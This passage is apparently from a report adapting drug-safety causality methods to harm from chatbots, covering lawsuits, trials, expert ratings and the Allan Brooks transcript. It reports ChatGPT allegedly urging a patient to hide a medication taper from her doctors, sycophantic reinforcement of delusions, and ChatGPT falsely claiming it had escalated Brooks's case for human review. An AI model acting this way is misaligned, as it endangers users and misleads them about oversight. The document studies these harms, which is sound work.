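The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death has the same two steps, but so far the evidence comes mainly from one side. Her parents filed it in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), she was 31, worked on machine learning at Amazon and died in February. The family's law firm says the county medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which doctors diagnose when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause.

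The complaint described in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026) alleges that Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing her medicine because she feared its effect on her job search, and that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. The autopsy found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the model was an older one and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

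If the drug level is right, it is strong evidence that Wan was taking too little medicine. An assessor would still want to reconcile it with the allegation that her dose had fallen to zero. The amount of lamotrigine in the blood roughly halves each day in most adults, so a measurable level suggests that she had taken some in her last week or so. Epilepsy itself is another possible cause, because people who take every tablet sometimes die in this way. The Naranjo scale helps little here, because its item on blood levels covers only toxic levels, and a patient who has died cannot score points for improving when the drug is stopped or reacting again when it is restarted.

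The conversations are the most important evidence for the step from ChatGPT to the taper, and there seem to be many of them. They might show that ChatGPT proposed each reduction, or that Wan had already decided to taper and was asking how to do it. Until a court or an independent expert has examined them in full, any score for this step would depend on how the complaint presents them.

Another lawsuit from the same month alleges harm through both advice and conversation. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports the claims of David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, suggested doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. An assessor would have to consider the medicines,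 the conversations and the troubles that led him to consult ChatGPT as possible causes.

French drug safety staff have begun to receive cases of harm from AI advice as ordinary reports. Five regional centres, in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, contributed to Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues (2026), *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions*. In November 2026 the national medicines agency (ANSM) warned the public about the dangers of AI advice on medicines in *Médicaments et traitements*. The agency had counted eight cases between 2024 and 2026, one of which led to a hospital stay, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026). The cases included paracetamol overdoses and excessive use of migraine drugs, and the true number may be much higher, as Jonniaux (2026) notes in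 *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*.

News accounts of the eight cases differ in how directly they link the AI to the harm. What's Up Doc describes medication incidents that came after someone had used an AI, which establishes only the timing. Loupia (2026), in *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*, describes patients who had followed an AI's advice. Dabjat (2026), in *« L’IA ne remplace pas le conseil d’un professionnel de santé », alerte l’ANSM*, refers to wrong recommendations from chatbots. An assessor needs the chatbot's reply, or at least a reliable account of it, to show that the recommendation was wrong, because a patient who misread a correct answer could have had the same overdose.

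Drug safety centres can accept these cases because a medicine is involved. The paracetamol goes in the suspect product field, a coder can record an overdose, and the chatbot appears in the written narrative if someone mentioned it. Ms A's case has no such obvious place, and the same centre might well have recorded it as a suspected reaction to methylphenidate.

### Illness that comes before heavy use

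Ms A's uncertain starting point is an example of what drug researchers call protopathic bias. For example, someone takes painkillers for headaches caused by an undiagnosed brain tumour, and when doctors later find the tumour, the painkillers seem to have caused it. Early mania can likewise lead to heavy chatbot use, which an assessor may then mistake for the cause of the mania.

The same reversal can occur when the harm comes from advice. If Wan's symptoms worsened as her dose fell, she would have had more to ask about, and the taper would have caused some of her thousands of messages. A high message count in the final weeks would then reflect how ill she was at least as much as how far the chatbot had influenced her.

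When heavy chatbot use may be both a symptom and a cause of an illness, an assessor does not have to conclude that the chatbot started the illness, because medicine already counts a worsened illness as an adverse event. The assessor can instead judge whether the illness became more severe, or worsened faster, than it would have without the chatbot.

Assessors can reduce this problem by dating the illness from its first sign rather than from the hospital admission. They should look for that sign outside the chat log, because the log begins only when the chatbot use does. For Ms A, messages to friends or colleagues during her 36 hours on call would help more than more of the chat log. If she was already writing to them about finding her brother, question 2 would have a clear answer.

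### What recovery can show

In hospital, Ms A received antipsychotics and a sedative, stopped taking a stimulant and presumably slept, so we can't infer much about ChatGPT's role from her recovery. Pierre and colleagues do not say whether she still had access to ChatGPT there.

Doctors can't ethically delay treating an agitated, psychotic patient to see whether a week without a chatbot helps, so dechallenge is least informative in the most severe cases. It could work better for milder harm, such as dependence on a companion app or poor sleep, where a person can stop using the chatbot for two weeks, change nothing else and keep a diary.

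Even then, improvement may come before stopping. A man who starts to doubt that he has discovered a new law of physics has less reason to discuss it with a chatbot every night. His relatives may remember that he got better after he stopped, even though he stopped because he was already getting better. Dated messages could show which happened first. Improvement after a relative or hospital took the phone away would be better evidence than improvement after a user lost interest, because the user's recovery would not have determined when the chats stopped.

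The bromide case shows what makes a dechallenge convincing. The man's doctors could measure the bromide and watch its effects on his blood disappear, and he stayed well after he stopped the antipsychotic. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot user would be someone who stops chatting, recovers, comes off the antipsychotic and stays well, with no other change that explains the recovery. Ms A did not stay well, but she went back to the chatbot, so her case doesn't test this either.

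### Hours, messages or content

The answer to question 8 in Ms A's case depends on what counts as a dose. Before her first admission, she used ChatGPT briefly but intensely, and the replies encouraged her. Before her second, she had extensive conversations with a model that encouraged her less. If dose means hours of use, her second exposure was probably larger, yet her hospital stay was shorter, which counts against a dose effect. If dose means the amount of validation, her second exposure was smaller, and the shorter stay is consistent with a dose effect.

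A simpler explanation for the shorter second stay is that her doctors already knew cariprazine worked. At the first admission, they had tried two other antipsychotics before it. Question 8 therefore stays at zero.

Content is the better measure for harm through conversation because the suspected mechanism is what the chatbot writes, but it is harder to count. One reply can contain both a warning and an encouragement, and ChatGPT's replies about Ms A's brother, taken together, contained both. A reader who is losing touch with reality may notice only the encouragement. Ms A also asked for magical realism and got some of it, so she helped shape the content she received. Assessors should therefore record hours, messages and endorsing replies separately, and note which replies came only after the user pushed for them.

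When harm comes through a chatbot's advice, the number of hours or messages hardly matters. One reply may have been enough to harm the man with bromide poisoning. It matters more whether the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, how clearly it did so, and whether later replies repeated or corrected it. The dose to measure is that of the bromide, paracetamol or lamotrigine, for which doctors already have units.

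### A different model under the same name

Ms A's account switched to GPT-5 automatically. An assessor can tell that her relapse followed a different exposure only because she noticed a difference and her doctors recorded it. A relative would probably have reported that she went back to ChatGPT and fell ill again, which sounds like a textbook rechallenge.

Ms A's score depends on whether the assessor treats the two models as the same product. If so, the assessor could give her 2 points on question 4 for a positive rechallenge. An assessor who treats them as related products would give no points on question 4, but would add 1 point on question 9 for an earlier reaction to something similar if they scored her second admission as a new event. Treating the models as related is more sensible because the suspected cause is the model's tendency to agree, which had apparently changed.

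A case report should also include the model, the dates, any standing instructions and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. Without these details, researchers who replay the conversation cannot know how closely their test resembles the original. Ms A, for example, had given the chatbot a name and told it to act as a therapist, so even an unchanged GPT-4o would have behaved differently in a replay without those instructions.

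### Compared with what?

A drug is usually compared with no drug, but a chatbot can be compared with at least three possible alternatives, and these comparisons give different answers in the same case.

| Case | No chatbot | A safer chatbot | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | She might have slept, or searched the internet for her brother all night | It might have refused to play along and urged her to sleep | A friend would probably have worried, if one was awake |
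| Bromide | He might have given up, or found bromide elsewhere | It would have asked why and warned him not to eat it | A doctor would almost certainly not have suggested it |
| Wan, as alleged | She might have kept taking her tablets, or cut them alone | It would have refused to plan the taper and sent her to a doctor | A neurologist would have advised against it or supervised it |

The choice of comparison matters most when the complaint is about something the chatbot failed to do. Eichenberger and colleagues criticise GPT-3.5 for not giving a specific warning or asking the reason for the question, and compare it with a medical professional. Compared with no chatbot, the mention of bromide may have harmed the man, but the missing warning did not, because he would have had no warning without ChatGPT either. A missing warning can still be a cause of harm if the chatbot replaced someone who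 would have given one, such as a pharmacist the patient would otherwise have rung.

According to Law360, Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, which compares it to a doctor. EconoTimes also describes product-liability claims, which often depend on whether the maker could have built a safer product. OpenAI's reply that newer models handle emergencies better suggests comparing ChatGPT with one of those models, but it does not establish that a newer model would have saved Wan.

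Assessors should score causality by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the chatbot, as they do for drugs. This keeps the scores comparable with those for medicines and allows for people who would have done the same dangerous thing anyway. However, it doesn't count a chatbot's failure to help when a user describes an emergency. Drug safety staff deal with a similar problem by judging separately whether a harm was preventable, and chatbot assessors could do the same, using a safer chatbot as the comparison.

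A human professional is a fair standard only when the user would realistically have consulted one. Loupia notes that the French agency asks people to check a chatbot's answer against the leaflet in the medicine box or with a health professional. The leaflet is a realistic comparison for a paracetamol overdose, since the patient probably had one at home. It is much less clear who or what else would have answered Ms A, who was awake at night and asking about her dead brother.

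## Clinical trials of mental health apps and chatbots

Ms A's doctors could not know how she would have fared without ChatGPT. A randomised trial can't show that for one person either, but it can for a group. Researchers randomly assign people to use a product or do something else, then compare how often harm occurs. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested a therapy chatbot called Limbic Care for six weeks on American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Of those who got the chatbot, 37% reported at least one adverse event, compared with 38% of those who got the same exercises in a digital workbook. The chatbot therefore did not make adverse events noticeably more common than the workbook did, though the 37% would look alarming without that comparison.

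Random assignment also prevents bias from illness that comes before heavy use, because early mania can't affect which group someone is assigned to. The bias returns if researchers compare heavy and light users within the chatbot group, because participants chose how much to use it.

Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether an app caused a change in symptoms. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health. Symptoms of depression fell considerably within ten weeks, but people often join such studies when they feel bad, and many would have improved anyway. In the Limbic trial, the workbook group improved about as much as the chatbot group. Harm is just as hard to attribute to an app. Hull and colleagues classed 57.2% of their participants as non-responding, and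 nobody can say whether some of them would have recovered without the app.

### How researchers have recorded harm in app trials

A comparison between trial groups is useful only if researchers look for harm in both. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, examined 23 completed randomised trials from an international registry. In the main results, researchers reported adverse events for only 6 trials, stated that there had been none for 7, called them "not applicable" for 2, and did not mention them for 8. In some trials with no reported events, participants had dropped out for reasons that looked like adverse events, including serious ones.

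Definitions also varied. Three teams used a symptom checklist, while another counted only a worsening on the trial's main outcome measure. Only five addressed relatedness, usually by having the research team or an independent committee consider the timing and the participant's condition. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) similarly found that researchers had collected no safety data in 8 of its 23 studies.

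The largest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), covers mental health apps. Of its 171 trials, 55 reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% deteriorated, but the rate varied between groups by much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular app.

The review also compared the odds of getting worse between app users and controls. The odds ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.01, where 1 means equal odds and a lower value favours the apps. If 8% of controls got worse, that would correspond to about 6.4% of app users, with a plausible range from 5.1% to 8.1%. The trials therefore give fairly good evidence against a large average increase in deterioration. Nearly all of the interval lies on the side of benefit, although results like this are usually summarised as "no difference"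 because the interval includes 1.

The interval does not rule out harm to some users. If an app prevented deterioration in five people out of a hundred and caused it in three others, the number who deteriorated would still fall by two. A symptom score can also miss harm, since a person's depression score might well improve while they were becoming manic. The review's search ended in May 2024, before the generative chatbot trials described below were published.

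Closer monitoring can make a product look dangerous. Ye, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *The impact of mobile health interventions on patients with schizophrenia*, pooled four trials with 634 participants. About 19% of patients in the digital groups had an adverse event, compared with 9% of controls (odds ratio 2.30, 1.31 to 4.04). None of the trials documented an event directly attributable to the app or device. Ye and colleagues suspect that digital monitoring picked up events that went unnoticed in the control groups. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* adds that tracking symptoms may amplify them or appear to amplify them. Both explanations are plausible, but real harm could produce the same numbers. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both groups the same question every week.

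### Four randomised trials of generative chatbots

Many older therapy chatbots chose from scripted replies, whereas generative chatbots compose each reply. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots. None of the studies defined an adverse event, and only two described formal monitoring.

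Those two were both randomised trials. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported on Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative version of the Woebot app with a scripted one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. The table lists these three alongside the Limbic trial.

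| Chatbot and number of users | Comparison | Length | How staff looked for harm | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 106 | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Clinicians supervised all replies | 15 interventions over safety concerns, 13 corrections of replies |
| Generative Woebot, 81 | Scripted Woebot | 2 weeks | Monitoring of messages and study assessments; review of all 2,207 generated texts afterwards | No serious or device-related events |
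| Limbic Care, 322 | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | Weekly question to participants; clinical researchers read the answers | 190 events, none serious |
| ChatMind, 44; ChatGPT, 60 | No chatbot | 3 weeks | Automatic crisis detection in ChatMind; ChatGPT's own safeguards | No events |

The Limbic trial came closest to medical practice. Each week, participants said whether they had had any new adverse physical or mental health event, whatever the cause. Clinical researchers then checked the descriptions against the definition of "serious" in an international standard for device studies. But they did not formally rate whether each event was related to the app. They noted that only one of the 190 reports mentioned the app negatively, and it came from someone whose work stress the app had not relieved. Relying on participants to mention the app misses anyone who was harmed by it but did not suspect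 it.

Campellone and colleagues do not say who decided that no event was device-related. Staff at Woebot Health and Limbic helped run the trials of their own companies' products, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company make that judgement.

Kuta and colleagues' trial recorded no adverse events, most likely because the researchers did not ask participants about them. When researchers asked the Limbic participants, more than a third reported an event over six weeks. If Kuta's team had asked 147 people the same question over three weeks, someone would surely have reported at least a minor illness, such as a cold. Dropout could also hide harm, since only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions.

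Without an agreed definition of an adverse event, the same Therabot trial has been reported in conflicting ways. Olisaeloka and colleagues treat the 13 corrected replies, which included medical advice, as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, cites the trial as having had none. Neither count fits the medical definition. An inappropriate reply is a problem with the product, and it leads to an adverse event only if something then happens to the user. Some of the 15 safety interventions probably did involve adverse events, if the users' suicidal thoughts were new or had worsened. That number can't be compared with the waiting-list group, because those 104 people had no chatbot and so sent no messages for staff to read.

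The Woebot trial did allow a fair comparison of messages, because the same software scanned both groups for language suggesting an intention to cause harm. The software flagged about 25% of people using the generative version and 17% of those using the scripted one. With around 80 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

### No events among 300 users

None of the 322 people who received Limbic Care reported a serious adverse event. If the true risk were 1% per person, the chance that 300 users would all avoid such an event would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no events among 300 people is therefore barely compatible with a true risk of 1%.

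Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

For Limbic Care, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the rate of serious events over six weeks. If a million similar people used the app for that long, as many as 9,000 serious events would be compatible with the trial, though the true number could be far lower. For the 81 users of generative Woebot, the upper limit is 3.7% over two weeks. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 users with no events.

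The calculation assumes that staff would have heard about any event. About 17% of the Limbic group did not answer the final weekly survey, and a participant admitted to a psychiatric ward would be quite likely to miss it. Counting only the roughly 267 who answered raises the upper limit to 1.1%. For Kuta and colleagues' 60 ChatGPT users, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 5%, but this means little if nobody asked them about adverse events.

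The ceiling also applies to serious events from any cause. A trial needs far more people to show that a chatbot makes a rare event more common. If the event normally happened to 1 person in 1,000 and the chatbot doubled the risk, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The four trials in the table gave a chatbot to 613 people in total.

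### Safer users and safer chatbots

Researchers excluded many of the people most at risk from these trials. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that Heinz and colleagues excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a suicide attempt in the past year. The Limbic trial excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm or had recently changed their psychiatric medication. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that exclusion was the main way researchers limited risk in digital trials generally.

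Screening participants this way is a defensible way to begin testing, but consumer chatbots don't screen their users. The Therabot trial would probably have excluded Paul because of his bipolar disorder. It might have accepted Ms A, who had no history of psychosis or mania, but with only 106 users it could easily have included nobody like her.

Trials can include people with psychosis if researchers monitor them closely. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes a preliminary study in which a facilitator attended every session and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. Its definition of an adverse event covered worsening psychosis, suicidal thoughts, and increased anxiety and agitation. This definition captures harm from conversation much better than a depression score does, but it doesn't cover physical illness. Patients had formal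 psychiatric ratings only before and after treatment, so detecting a brief relapse in between depended on the facilitator.

Supervision also changes the product being tested. When clinicians corrected Therabot's replies, the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and the clinicians. A consumer using the chatbot without supervision would have been left with the uncorrected medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

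Other teams used lighter supervision, though still more than most consumers get. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, an uncontrolled pilot, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met their criteria for contacting the person. The randomised study *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) combined automatic moderation with a daily manual review, which flagged nobody. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* made the chatbot available only during scheduled sessions, so participants could not keep talking to it through the night.

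The trials also involved much less use than the cases that prompted concern. Limbic users averaged 61 minutes over six weeks. Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages during the study, roughly what Bowen Wan averaged in little more than a day. McFadyen and colleagues removed app sessions of 93 minutes or longer from their figures on time spent, treating them as measurement errors, such as a phone left open. They also dropped nine people with extreme changes in symptoms from some exploratory analyses. These steps are reasonable for estimating an average, but an investigator looking for harm would want to examine the longest sessions and most extreme changes first.

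This evidence contains little about harm through advice. The Woebot developers instructed their model not to give medical advice and checked its output before users saw it. Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group used an ordinary consumer product, but the researchers asked them to discuss whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week. Probably few of them were considering a medical decision such as changing an epilepsy drug.

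A chatbot company could run a much larger trial without taking the product away from anyone. It could randomly assign tens of thousands of consenting users to one of two versions, as Campellone and colleagues did on a small scale, and ask both groups the same questions about their health. An outside committee could judge the serious events without knowing which version each person used. The trial would show whether one version caused more harm than the other, but not whether either was safer than using no chatbot.

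## Tests of the chatbot and records of the conversation

A drug trial may need thousands of people to detect a rare harm, but researchers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in a day. They can also read what a chatbot wrote to someone who later fell ill, and sometimes run the same conversation again. These tests and records give more detail about the chatbot's behaviour than doctors usually have about a drug's. But they contain little about the patient's health, so researchers can't rely on them alone to judge whether the chatbot caused the harm.

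### Expert ratings of chatbot answers

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect the patients' identities, chose 100 cases in ten specialties and made ten variants of each. For every case, three physicians rated things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. In total, physicians gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Their nine-point scale covered the harm of doing something wrong and of leaving out something necessary. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe.

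Software then compared each AI system's answers with the rated list. The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Assessors would probably not count most of these as harm caused by the chatbot if they compared using it with having no chatbot. The software often scored an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages are not rates of real clinical events.

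Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked a test called VERA-MH, which covers conversations about suicide. Language models played ten invented users with different levels of risk, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 replied to them. Three clinicians independently rated each of the 90 conversations on five points:

- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
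- whether it asked about that risk
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept within the limits of an AI

Of the resulting 1,350 ratings, 322 (23.9%) were "high potential for harm". Of these, 144 were given because the chatbot had not clearly established whether the user was suicidal or safe, and 10 because it gave information about suicide methods. The 23.9% is a share of ratings, not of conversations or users, and failing to ask about a user's safety counts the same in it as describing a suicide method.

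Agreement between the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. That is about as good as the best results for causality scales, probably because the raters could see everything they were judging. But the most common disagreement (63 of 229) was an extreme one, between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because one failed item is enough for the worst rating. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company whose staff developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

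Language models can do this rating too. Four models that used the clinicians' form agreed with one another at 0.78. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language models scoring answers had an alpha of 0.042. The form's 30 specific items may explain much of the difference.

### Dangerous answers without a patient

One of Wu and colleagues' test cases describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a cautious second infusion, which was dangerous because it could set off a worse reaction. The patient is fictional, so nobody gave the infusion.

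*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident leads to harm and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. A rating of potential harm concerns a hazard. An adverse event follows only if a real person asks a similar question, gets a similar answer and acts on it, and the action injures someone.

People don't always follow a chatbot's recommendations. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors often left out sound recommendations from the model. Patients presumably ignore some bad recommendations as well, though we can't tell from this study how many.

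Raters may also mark an answer as risky when it would help many readers. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) used 226 chatbot answers that experts had labelled for medical, ethical and legal risk. An answer counted as a medical risk if it contained inaccurate medical information, whatever happened afterwards. In one example, a patient with chronic lung disease asked how to stop it getting worse, and the chatbot's suggestions included regular exercise. The expert objected that patients should not force themselves into breathlessness. That warning is fair, but exercise is a normal part of rehabilitation for the disease.

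Like laboratory tests of a drug, hazard findings can help someone assess a real case by making a suspected harm more plausible and suggesting what to look for. A database should keep these findings separate from adverse events, because the number of findings depends on how many questions researchers ask.

A good test score is also weak evidence of safety in long conversations. Bentley and colleagues stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words, and only one "high potential for harm" rating was for excessive validation. The best-known cases of delusion involved far longer conversations.

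### Allan Brooks's million words

In May 2025, while talking to ChatGPT, Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's fate depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness, the episode lasted about three weeks and the conversation took 300 hours. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's beliefs, including the belief that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die.

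With a full transcript, an assessor does not have to rely on Brooks's memory of what ChatGPT wrote. The order of the messages is especially valuable because it shows who first suggested a discovery. ChatGPT reinforced Brooks's belief if it agreed with a discovery he had announced, but it may have supplied the belief if it made the suggestion first. The order also shows whether a warning came before or after Brooks was convinced. Timestamps could help an assessor judge rival causes such as lack of sleep. If all 300 hours fell within three weeks, Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day, which would have left little time for sleep.

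A transcript shows what someone wrote, but not whether it is true. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Someone who read only the transcript would think that the company had received a report that day. Assessors should also check users' statements, for example by contacting a user's pharmacy if he writes that he has stopped taking his tablets.

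Brooks then emailed OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he complained, the next reply was a generic message about AI errors. A drug company would have had to treat a similar email about a medicine as a spontaneous report.

Adler also analysed the transcript with software that OpenAI and MIT had developed to detect behaviour such as excessive agreement. According to Futurism, the software found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and praise of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90%. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that these figures come from a single sample of 200 messages. They are good evidence of ChatGPT's behaviour in that sample, but the rates over the whole three weeks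 could differ.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, also recounts that Brooks recovered partly by asking Google's Gemini for its opinion. This makes his diagnosis less certain, because psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence, and Brooks changed his mind when he got such evidence. He may have had a delusion that was already weakening, or he may have been a healthy man whom a persuasive chatbot had badly misled. Either would be an adverse event, but they would need different MedDRA terms. Choosing between them would require a clinical examination from the time, not just a transcript.

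### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives did. The researchers wrote 28 codes for features such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and a language model applied them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed moderately with the human majority, with a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the humans.

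For the most serious topics, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 expressions of violent thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often chatbots responded to violent thoughts with encouragement, so neither can be relied on.

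The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic.

The study has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so they cannot say how often chatbots claim sentience or flatter users who stay well. A feature that appears in all 19 logs might also appear in most long conversations. Comparing these logs with those of people who used chatbots as heavily but came to no harm would be much more informative.

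Logs can also show when a user returned to the chatbot, which assessors need to know to judge rechallenge. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who nearly died after what he describes as a religious mania. He logged back in within days of waking up in hospital, and alleges that ChatGPT tried to draw him back into the same beliefs. The logs can confirm when he returned and what ChatGPT wrote, but an assessor would need his medical notes to know whether his symptoms came back.

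### Investigating the system

A transcript seldom shows why a chatbot wrote what it did. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for finding the causes of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods or writing software. It divides possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The table applies the framework to Paul, the invented man with bipolar disorder who stopped taking his lithium.

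| Type of cause | What it covers | Main records needed | What they might show about Paul's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model | Technical documents, a log of changes, the instructions | Training had made this version too agreeable |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's messages, search results, details of any tools | Paul had never mentioned his bipolar disorder |
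| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | Replies, and any reasoning the model wrote out first | It knew about the disorder but did not connect it with lithium |

These explanations would require different repairs. If Paul had mentioned his disorder months earlier, for example, the fault might be in the software that decides which old messages the model sees. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They use "cognitive" only as a label for visible failures and do not assume that the system thinks like a person.

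System factors apply to chatbots almost unchanged. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An outsider would have been unlikely to work this out without a log of the changes. Contextual factors need some adjustment, because tools matter less in most conversations and the user's messages matter more.

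The category of cognitive errors is harder to apply, because an investigator has to know what the system should have done. An agent that deletes the wrong file has plainly failed, but an investigator may doubt whether a chatbot's praise counts as a failure, as a coder using the device problem codes would. The category is easier to apply to advice, which an investigator can compare with medical guidelines.

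The framework has no category for the user's health. An investigator could explain every reply Paul received and still not know whether he would have relapsed anyway. The framework should therefore supplement a causality scale. Investigators could use it to explain the chatbot's behaviour and record the results under the device codes for investigation findings and root causes, while doctors judge the effect on Paul.

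### Running the conversation again

OpenAI responded to Adler's findings by saying that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved replies to people in distress. Investigators could test a claim like this by replay, in which they give a model the recorded conversation up to a suspect reply and let it write that reply again.

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a single run of a test proves little. Investigators should repeat the test many times and decide beforehand what counts as a dangerous reply. Raters should not know which version of the chatbot produced each reply.

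Suppose investigators replay the moment when Paul wrote that lithium dulled his thinking. They count a reply as dangerous if it supports stopping the drug or leaves the decision to him without mentioning a doctor. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the investigators ran | Dangerous replies in 200 runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's version, with the full conversation | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
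| Paul's version, with the lithium message alone | 50 | 25% | 20% to 31% |
| A newer version, with the full conversation | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

These results would show that the reply Paul received was typical of that version at that point in the conversation. The weeks of talk about his battery made a dangerous reply much more likely. The newer version would probably have answered him better, which is relevant to whether the company could have prevented the harm.

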